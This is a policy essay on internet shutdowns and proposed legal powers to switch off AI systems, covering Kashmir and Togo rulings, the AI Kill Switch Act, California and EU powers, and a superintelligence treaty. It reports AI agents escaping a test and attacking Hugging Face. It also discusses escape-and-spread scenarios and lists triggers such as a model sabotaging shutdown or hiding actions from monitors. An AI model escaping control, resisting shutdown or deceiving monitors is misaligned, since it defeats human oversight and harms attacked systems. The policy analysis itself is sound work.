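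Tanzania cut off internet access nationwide for five days from 29 October 2025, during protests over an election, while security forces shot protesters. Residents filmed the violence and released the recordings in small batches. In January 2026, Iran imposed one of its longest national internet blackouts during mass protests, and by 12 February a rights group based in the United States had confirmed 7,002 killings. Access Now campaigns against all internet shutdowns, so its claims about governments' motives call for more caution than its shutdown counts, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the timing of these two.

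### The human-rights test

Human rights law allows governments to restrict communication under certain conditions. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, set out the five-step test for such restrictions that India's Supreme Court adopted in an earlier privacy case. A restriction that fails any step is unlawful. The test would apply, for example, if an education ministry cut a country's internet for three hours on every morning of the school-leaving exams.

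The ministry first needs a basis in law, meaning a published statute that gives it this power, because people cannot obey or challenge a rule they have never seen. It must also have a legitimate aim, such as keeping exams fair, rather than an illegitimate one, such as hiding its own leak of the exam papers.

The shutdown must then be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. This one probably is, since nobody can send answers to a phone that has no connection. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work. The ministry's shutdown fails this test, because teachers could collect the phones at the door.

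If there were no milder measure, a court would still have to weigh the harm against the benefit. Lawyers call this step proportionality in the narrow sense, because they also use "proportionality" for the whole test. Stopping card payments and online medical appointments for millions of people does a lot of harm to prevent some cheating. Rosson and Anthonio call exam shutdowns inherently disproportionate, which is probably right, but a judge could strike down this shutdown without reaching this step.

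Somebody also has to review whether the order met these conditions when officials issued it and whether it still does, because a shutdown that was necessary during a riot may not be necessary a week later.

A government that wanted to shut down a hospital's AI system to prevent long-term lock-in would probably have the most trouble proving necessity. It could instead require the hospital to keep its radiologists in practice, which would reduce the risk of lock-in and leave the service running. The government would have a much stronger case if the system were already attacking other networks and nobody could isolate it.

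### Eighteen months in Kashmir

On 4 August 2019, mobile phones, landlines and the internet stopped working in the Kashmir valley. The next day, the Indian government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, a state of about 12.5 million people. It was unclear how far the shutdown extended beyond the valley. According to Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, the state government said in an affidavit that it had imposed similar restrictions, except on landlines, in the state's Jammu and Ladakh regions. The Solicitor General later told the Supreme Court that the state had never restricted the internet in either region.

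Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the court on 10 August. She said she could not publish her paper's Srinagar edition for two months. The government replied that militants and their supporters abroad would use social media to incite violence. It also said that it could not block only some websites, because it had tried this in 2017 without success. It first refused to give the petitioners its orders, and later gave the court only eight sample orders.

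Justice Ramana (2020) delivered the judgment in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020, more than five months after the shutdown began. He held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, but left open whether access itself is a right. Officials had to publish every suspension order so that people could challenge it in court. They could not suspend the internet indefinitely, and a review committee had to reconsider each suspension every seven working days. Where the internet stayed off, officials had to immediately consider restoring hospital services, limited online banking and government websites. The court also rejected the argument that selective blocking was impossible, because accepting it would give the government "a free pass to put a complete internet blockage every time".

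But the court did not apply its own test to Kashmir. It had not seen all the orders, so it told the authorities to review them and revoke any that broke the rules. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, who acted for one of the parties, argue that it could at least have decided a simpler question, which was whether police inspectors-general could issue such orders. They had issued four of the eight sample orders, and the court never answered the petitioners' argument that the rules did not allow this.

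Four days after the judgment, the government restored mobile internet, but only at 2G speed, which is too slow for video, and only for approved websites. It later lifted the website restrictions but kept the speed limit. The region had about 73 mobile internet subscriptions for each fixed line, so the limit affected nearly everyone.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, an association of journalists asked the Supreme Court of India to restore 4G for telemedicine, remote work and online lessons. In May 2020, the court passed the question to a committee of senior officials. The committee met twice and postponed the matter for two months, and the government offered to show the minutes only to the judges, in a sealed envelope. The petitioners told the court that the government had never set up the review committee on which the first judgment relied. 4G returned on 5 February 2021, 18 months after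 the shutdown began.

The judgment changed the law. Officials now have to publish their orders, and since November 2020 each order has expired after 15 days, although they can issue another. The reviewers are still senior civil servants. PRS India's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* describes draft rules under which home secretaries issue the orders, and the cabinet secretary or a state's chief secretary heads the committee that reviews them. Anyone who wants an independent review still has to go to court, where the Kashmir petitioners waited five months and got no immediate relief.

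India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, second only to Myanmar's 95. Access Now counted 121 in India in 2019 and still counted 116 in 2023, so the judgment is unlikely to explain the fall.

### Togo's missing law

The Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) decided a similar case in June 2020. Togo had cut the internet during anti-government protests in September 2017, and Amnesty International's Togolese branch sued along with other groups and a journalist. The government argued that the protests threatened national security. The court found that no Togolese law authorised the shutdown, so the government had violated freedom of expression. It ordered Togo to pay compensation and to prevent a repetition.

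The ECOWAS judges could rule against Togo at the first step, legality, without assessing how dangerous the protests were. This makes legality a more useful safeguard than it may seem, especially for a court that cannot check secret intelligence. But a government can pass this test by enacting a broad law. India already had rules on suspending the internet, so a court that wanted to protect Kashmiris had to question the government's account of the danger, which judges are usually reluctant to do.

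Togo restricted the internet again despite the court's ruling. When protests broke out in June 2025, the authorities blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, some for as long as three months. From 1 July to 5 September, they also slowed the internet between 9 a.m. and midnight so much that it was practically useless. In 2025, the same regional court ruled against Senegal over a shutdown. Such rulings give the people who sue some compensation and a precedent, but they come years too late to restore the service, and the court relies on governments to obey it.

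### What the estimates leave out

Mukhopadhyay and Gupta cite an estimate that network disruptions cost India more than $1.3 billion in 2019. It comes from Top10VPN, a website that reviews tools for getting around such blocks. Such estimates usually multiply a region's daily economic output by the share assumed to depend on the internet and by the number of days the shutdown lasts. If a region produces $20 million a day and a quarter of that is assumed to depend on the internet, the estimated cost of a 100-day shutdown is $500 million.

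The result depends largely on the assumed share, which is little more than a guess. The method also counts a sale as lost when the customer buys the same thing a week later. But it leaves out the losses from businesses that never reopen, and it assigns no value to a call to a doctor that someone was unable to make.

Kashmir's chamber of commerce estimated much higher losses, about 179 billion rupees (roughly $2.5 billion) for the first 120 days of the lockdown in the valley. Its estimate covered the entire lockdown, including restrictions on movement, closed shops and missing tourists. One valley can hardly have lost more from the internet shutdown alone than all of India did. The chamber also represented the businesses that had suffered. The effect of the internet shutdown is hard to separate from the rest because the government imposed all of it at once.

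Most of the evidence on how shutdowns affect health care and work is testimony. In January 2025, authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shut down the internet in Goma while rebels were attacking the city. A United Nations humanitarian official reported that aid work would remain "severely hindered" until access returned. In the Kashmir 4G case, the petitioners submitted accounts that a journalist had collected from doctors, teachers and business people. These accounts show which activities stopped, but not how many patients died as a result. The court's instruction about hospitals and online banking suggests that the judges took the harm to health care and work seriously, although they did not measure it.

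In Tamu, a township in Myanmar, the army cut phone lines and internet access during air strikes. An aid worker said that people there ran to their shelters whenever the signal dropped because they had learned that it meant an attack was coming.

Shutdowns like these are the nearest available evidence of the harm done by stopping a service once people depend on it (C1 in the two-period model). The harm appears to be serious and varied, but the available figures are too crude to estimate C1. Because the internet also carries nearly every other service, stopping a single AI system would normally do less damage, unless many hospitals and banks relied on it.

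### Cutting off critics

Most of the protest-related shutdowns of 2025 coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. Governments are therefore likely to use emergency powers to protect themselves when people protest against them. This is a good reason for any law on AI shutdowns to define the danger narrowly and let an outside body check it.

In Kashmir, Tanzania and Togo, the network was working normally, and the authorities objected to what people might say or organise on it. A government that stopped an AI system to prevent lock-in would instead be acting against a danger from the system itself. The record of internet shutdowns shows how governments misuse such powers and how slowly courts respond, but it provides little evidence about whether stopping a dangerous system would work.

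A ruler facing protests gains from cutting off the internet, but may want to keep an AI system running, however dangerous it is, if the police rely on it. With automated police, the greater risk may be that officials never use their power to stop the system.

How a government treats substitutes is one practical sign of its motive for a shutdown. Anyone who wants to silence a population has to close every alternative. Governments and armed forces cut off satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, because people were using it to get around other shutdowns. A health ministry that stops a faulty triage system, by contrast, has good reason to help hospitals find another way to sort their patients.

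### Shutting down the global internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, if an AI system escaped human control, was copying itself around the world and threatened humanity. He examines three ways to shut down the global internet, which might stop the copies from spreading and coordinating.

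The first uses the routing system. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and if all the large backbone networks withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would need to control almost all of the companies that run these networks at the same time, and most of them are probably based abroad.

The second method targets the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the easiest method politically for one government to carry out. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. But names exist mainly for human convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The shutdown could therefore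 hurt people a great deal and hardly affect the AI.

The third is physical disconnection. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it infeasible.

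All three would interfere with finance, public safety, traffic control and the systems that run power stations and factories. None would destroy the AI, so people would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate, and the pulse could do more harm to people than to a well-shielded AI. His remaining option, releasing other AI programs to hunt the first one, is speculative, and those programs might escape control too.

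Vermeer's paper is a preliminary assessment based on reasoning rather than tests. It covers what a government could physically do, not whether it has the authority to do it. For the internet, though, the practical obstacle and the problem of authority largely overlap. He doubts that a global shutdown would work unless many governments and companies agreed to it in time, and recommends that they plan a joint response before any crisis. The US government could do great damage to other countries' hospitals and banks by acting alone, but it probably could not complete the shutdown meant to justify that damage.

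## Laws that would let governments switch off AI

Togo lost in court because no Togolese law authorised its internet shutdown. The US Congress has never passed a law for switching off AI either, and officials relied on export controls when they took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London have proposed powers specifically for switching off AI, and the European Union already has such a power.

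### California's vetoed bill

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the first prominent attempt at such a law. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible ‘kill switch’* (2026), the shutdown requirement covered only models that the developer directly controlled, so it did not cover copies on other people's machines.

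Developers who used this capability also had to consider whether a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". This clause would have done little for the people who rely on an AI system. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a hospital uses it if the hospital bought its triage software from another firm. The bill did not entitle the hospital to any warning or substitute.

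Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He worried that it could stifle innovation, and he pointed out that smaller models, which it exempted, could also be dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. That objection is a good one if the concern is dependence, because a cheap model that sorts emergency patients can be harder to give up than an expensive one that writes advertisements.

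In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents but gives the state no power to stop a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives.

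The incident drew attention to the bill but probably did not prompt its drafting, since the copy on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu has since used the incident and others like it to argue that the bill is urgent. On 6 August he said that Congress had to pass it this year because advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

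The early draft may explain why the bill fits the incident so badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill applies to companies that offer their technology to outsiders, so an unreleased model might not be covered anyway. The Department of Homeland Security could change the definition of a covered company or technology by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

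### Whom the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says she expects few companies to reach that revenue. A hospital that only uses the software would have no duties under the act.

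Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time if officials are supposed to respond to an emergency.

The department would also have to consider requiring graduated steps. A company might first slow a model down or disable one of its capabilities, then suspend it, and shut it down only if that failed. The steps also include moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. This is the most useful provision for a hospital, but the department could consider it, decide not to require it, and still comply with the law.

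### The emergency order

The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning that a covered AI system had done one of the following outside a test:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;

- done something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;

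- concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;

- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself and would have to preserve the model's weights, so even a complete shutdown under this bill could be reversed. It would also have to tell users about the order as soon as practicable, but nobody would have to warn them beforehand.

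An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, wording that leaves out the harm done by the shutdown itself. The department must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the bill does not repeat this duty for emergency orders. Suppose a model used in 400 hospitals hides one of its actions from a monitoring program. The secretary would have to judge how serious and urgent that was, but would have no explicit duty to find out how many patients a shutdown would leave waiting. A court might read such a duty into the word "proportionate". California's vetoed bill was clearer, because it required developers to consider disruption when shutting a model down.

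A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. That court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September, so companies may expect little sympathy from it when officials cite a security danger.

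The bill gives no such right to the hospital or its patients. They might not see the evidence either, since the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information requests. An order would also have no end date, whereas an Indian internet suspension order expires after 15 days unless officials issue another. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require Congress to approve the order.

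Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or up to $20 million a day for breaking those on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold would owe its whole annual revenue from the technology after 25 days. The largest developers could afford the fine more easily, though they would have other reasons not to defy the government openly.

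As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. He has a better chance of getting a vote after that, because House Democrats will then hold the majority and have elected him to their leadership.

### Other powers, proposed and existing

A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stopping development would normally do less immediate harm than stopping a service, because a hospital could keep using its existing model.

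California has returned to the idea that Newsom rejected. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state officials and a panel of outside experts to recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the four experts, who include Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems. All four come from universities, government or the technology industry. The state's Office of Emergency Services also advised on the report, so disaster planners had a say, but nobody on the panel represented hospitals or patients.

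The resulting report proposes letting the state halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the company would have to obey the order while a court reviewed it, but could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency office would investigate each case afterwards.

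These limits resemble the necessity test that courts apply to internet shutdowns, and they make California's proposal better than the federal bill for people who depend on a service. The power would also be narrower in practice because it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's proposal would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

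None of this is law yet. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with them to enact the recommendations. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, could still interfere. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

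The European Commission already has a similar power over general-purpose AI models. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If the provider refuses, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Act does not require the Commission to consult the provider's customers. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so a hospital in Brazil could keep using the model.

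In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would combine a shutdown power with notice, a right to challenge an order in the High Court, and emergency exercises. The exercises could be the most valuable part of the proposal if they included hospitals, because they would then show which staff are missing.

| Power and status | Who decides | Trigger | Notice | Review | Duration |
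|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, in committee in late November 2026 | US Homeland Security secretary | A covered incident that has already occurred | Company informs users after the order, where practicable | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | No end date |
| California's recommendations, not yet law | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | Order takes effect at once | Courts, which could suspend the order | Until the imminent danger has passed |
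| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Provider normally has ten working days to respond | EU courts | No fixed end date |

California's proposal most sharply raises the question of whose votes count. Several of the world's largest AI companies are based there, so a state order could stop a service in Texas, Britain and Kenya at once. Californians can vote out a governor who gives a bad order, but users elsewhere can't. A federal power would make the official who gives the order answerable to all American voters, but not to users in other countries.

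### Who would carry out an order

A clear legal power is of little use if the company that receives the order cannot stop the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to do it. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off a data centre's electricity, the most drastic method.

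Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses from the most precise to the bluntest. A developer can monitor a system, revoke its credentials or shut down the model. If that fails, the operator of the data centre can shut down the building. After that, the government would have to either use untested or badly suited legal powers to compel many private companies to disconnect the network, or get the electricity cut off. If companies will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. Even cutting the power may not shut down a data centre, because data centres have their own backup supply, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their connection to the grid.

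Their main example shows how the AI Kill Switch Act could reach the wrong company. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The developer has no control over the adapted version. If the firm earns less than $500 million a year from it, the bill would not let the Homeland Security secretary give the firm an emergency order. The developer might be covered, but it could only cut off its other customers, who had no part in the problem.

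The blunter methods also harm more bystanders. The firm in this example uses a colocation data centre, where many companies keep their machines in one building. Cutting the electricity could shut down a payroll service or a hospital's records system along with the dangerous system.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) make the same point about scale in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Disconnecting one chip is very different from disconnecting a data centre, and broader actions may cause more disruption. They want officials to establish the source of an incident, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to check that it has worked. Officials would also need to know who depends on the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would not create a list of hospitals, banks or utilities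 that use a covered model, so the secretary might learn about some of them only when they reported problems.

### Objections to the American bill

The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers Klaassen and Frazier's complaint that such proposals are unclear, because it settles who would give the order. It is weaker on when an order would be justified. Lieu and Moran present the power as a response to catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but only one of the bill's four kinds of incident requires anyone to have been harmed. A model that conceals a trivial action from its monitoring software would qualify, and one that pursues a slightly different goal from the one its developer intended might too.

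The risk of misuse by officials is therefore a serious objection to the bill. A secretary who disliked a company could probably find a qualifying incident in almost any frontier model. The proportionality requirement, the report to Congress and court review are reasonable safeguards, but they work slowly or depend on the same officials. The bill would also leave other powers intact, so an administration that could not show a covered incident could still send an export control letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

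Another objection is that a kill switch gives attackers a new target, since anyone who took control of it could cut off millions of users. The bill's design avoids much of this risk. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no direct access to companies' servers and no universal switch. Attackers might still steal a company's shutdown controls or forge a government order. But companies that run their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did within five hours in June, so the bill probably adds little risk. It might even reduce the risk if the department's standards led companies to protect their controls better.

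DW objects that under that design, the government would still rely on the cooperation of private, for-profit companies. The fines and inspections that follow an order are meant to secure that cooperation. They are likely to work on a company with offices and bank accounts in the United States, as long as it controls the system.

The hardest objection to answer is that shutting down a model would disrupt the services that depend on it. The sponsors can point to the graduated steps, which would let the secretary disable one dangerous capability and leave the rest of a model running. Moran has also said that AI should keep advancing, as long as people "keep the capability to control the technology we build", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. But a power to stop a model gives people little control if using it would close emergency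 rooms. TechTarget reports that some businesses are already writing kill-switch terms into their contracts with AI suppliers. A large hospital group might negotiate a backup in the same way, but a small clinic has to accept the standard contract.

### No trigger for slow lock-in

Suppose the hospital's AI system works well for 15 years. It never hides anything, resists an instruction or causes an accident, and the hospital gradually loses every radiologist who could replace it. None of this would count as a covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act and California's proposed shutdown power both require an imminent danger, and the danger from the hospital's dependence is never imminent. California's existing law, SB 53, wouldn't cover this case either. It defines catastrophic risk by incidents such as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion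 in theft or damage, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

The American bill would also be triggered only by unintended conduct, but lock-in may come from systems that do exactly what their owners want. Automated police that obeyed every order from an unpopular ruler would not trigger it, although the argument from permanence is strongest for this kind of system. If the government had built and operated the system itself, without selling it to anyone, the bill would not apply at all.

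The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious negative effects on fundamental rights or "society as a whole", which could cover a gradual loss of influence over institutions. But the Commission would have to justify withdrawing a particular model, which would be difficult because dependence usually builds up across many models and thousands of separate decisions to stop training staff. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also focuses on more acute dangers, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which every signatory must assess.

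California's November report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Officials could use this power in response to a trend, before any disaster occurs. But it covers only how companies build AI, so it would not apply if a hospital became completely dependent on a model that people had designed.

A proposed California ballot initiative goes further. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, a new commission would review companies' plans for dealing with harms that include workforce displacement and loss of human control, and could change or revoke their annual certification. Displacing workers is one way that society can gradually become dependent on AI, so the initiative would give officials a reason to examine that process every year. However, its emergency orders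 would again be limited to imminent catastrophic harm.

Lawmakers have a good reason to leave slow lock-in out of emergency powers. No single day would call for an emergency order, and a trigger such as "excessive dependence" would be so vague that an official could apply it to nearly any successful product. But the bills may also make lock-in slightly worse. If the department takes disruption to critical infrastructure as seriously as it should, it will be most reluctant to stop the systems people depend on most. A supplier that persuaded more hospitals to dismiss staff and rely on its system would then be safer from a shutdown.

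Requiring a working fallback would address this directly. The graduated steps in the AI Kill Switch Act could include such a requirement, but the duty would fall on the company that makes the model, which doesn't employ radiologists. A rule on minimum trained staff therefore belongs in hospital licensing laws.

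## International halts and acting without permission

A government can use a national kill switch only on companies it can command. If the United States alone stopped its developers from building more capable models, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give this estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and propose a treaty that would make every country stop at once. Other writers doubt that such a treaty will come in time, and have asked what a single company, state or person might do without one.

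The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that it would probably kill everyone or permanently take power from humanity.

### A cap on training

The treaty would restrict training, the computation that produces a model, and leave people free to run finished models. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

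- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP.

- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, submit to monitoring and may use only approved techniques.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.

- Developers may adjust models that predate the treaty, using up to 10²³ FLOP.

The cap is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could keep running it but could not train a similar model from scratch. Scher and colleagues say their thresholds are guesses, which they set cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

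To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored data centre. It would be hard to break the rules with a smaller group, because even 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better algorithms would soon undermine that limit. Even if they improved only threefold a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites, after four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 18 days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could keep track of them through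 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, which could admit other states later. Each of the two countries would independently check on the other. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips, and a country that kept building ASI would face sanctions and eventually action to disrupt the project. The halt might last for decades.

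Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Their main model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has 191 members and probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. If a single ASI is enough to cause a catastrophe, a treaty that worked only as well as this one would fail to prevent it.

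### Leaving existing services running

Under this treaty, the hospital would keep its triage software. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute, ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often" (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Can a technology really be stopped?*). People would lose future improvements, possibly including cures, although Yudkowsky and Soares would allow medical AI that stays narrow and supervised. In the two-period model, the cost of acting now (C0) would be far lower than if the hospital lost its system overnight.

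The halt would also be easier to justify to the people it affects. Patients who rely on a service have a claim to notice and a substitute, but no patients rely yet on a model that hasn't been built. Investors have put money into future models, and a government could compensate them, as Germany compensated its nuclear operators.

Some of the legitimacy problem would remain. A council of two governments would decide what a researcher in Brazil may study, even though she could not vote for either government. The draft treaty has a procedure for settling disputes between member states, but she would have to persuade her own government to use it.

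The exemption for existing services also depends on technology that is not ready. Inspectors must be able to tell whether a chip is running an old model or training a new one. Barnett writes that if states could not trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The hospital would then lose its software. The exemption would also have to be narrower if somebody had trained a dangerous model before the treaty began, because governments would need to control how people run models as well as train them.

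A halt of this kind does little to reduce dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to go on building today's AI into their lives and economies, so after 20 years of a successful halt, the hospital might have no radiologists left. But the software it relied on would have barely changed, so managers could learn which patients it misjudges and train staff to cover for it. That is much harder when a new model arrives every few months.

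### The American bill and the companies' proposals

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such models, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

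The pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the treaty's cap. OpenAI used roughly that much to train GPT-4, according to *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024), an earlier proposal to limit computation. Aguirre also wanted to limit how fast models run, which would have affected existing services more directly.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But its protection for existing services looks weaker than the treaty's. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. If the hospital's supplier discovered that its model missed strokes in younger patients, the treaty would let it retrain the model, but under the bill it might have to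 wait for the new department first.

The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence, including the ability to deceive people. Scher and colleagues say current models already lie to their users, so a strict official might apply this ban to a model that hospitals use today. The department could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

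Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes some models already on sale. The bill as introduced instead requires a system to surpass people in most fields or to be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, so the definition could decide whether a service survives.

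Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on such an agreement. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. But an AI agreement would be harder to verify than their 1987 treaty, because inspectors could count the missiles it eliminated, while an improved algorithm fits on a memory stick.

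In September the bill had little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, but President Trump could veto the bill. He has told the United Nations that he opposes global control of AI.

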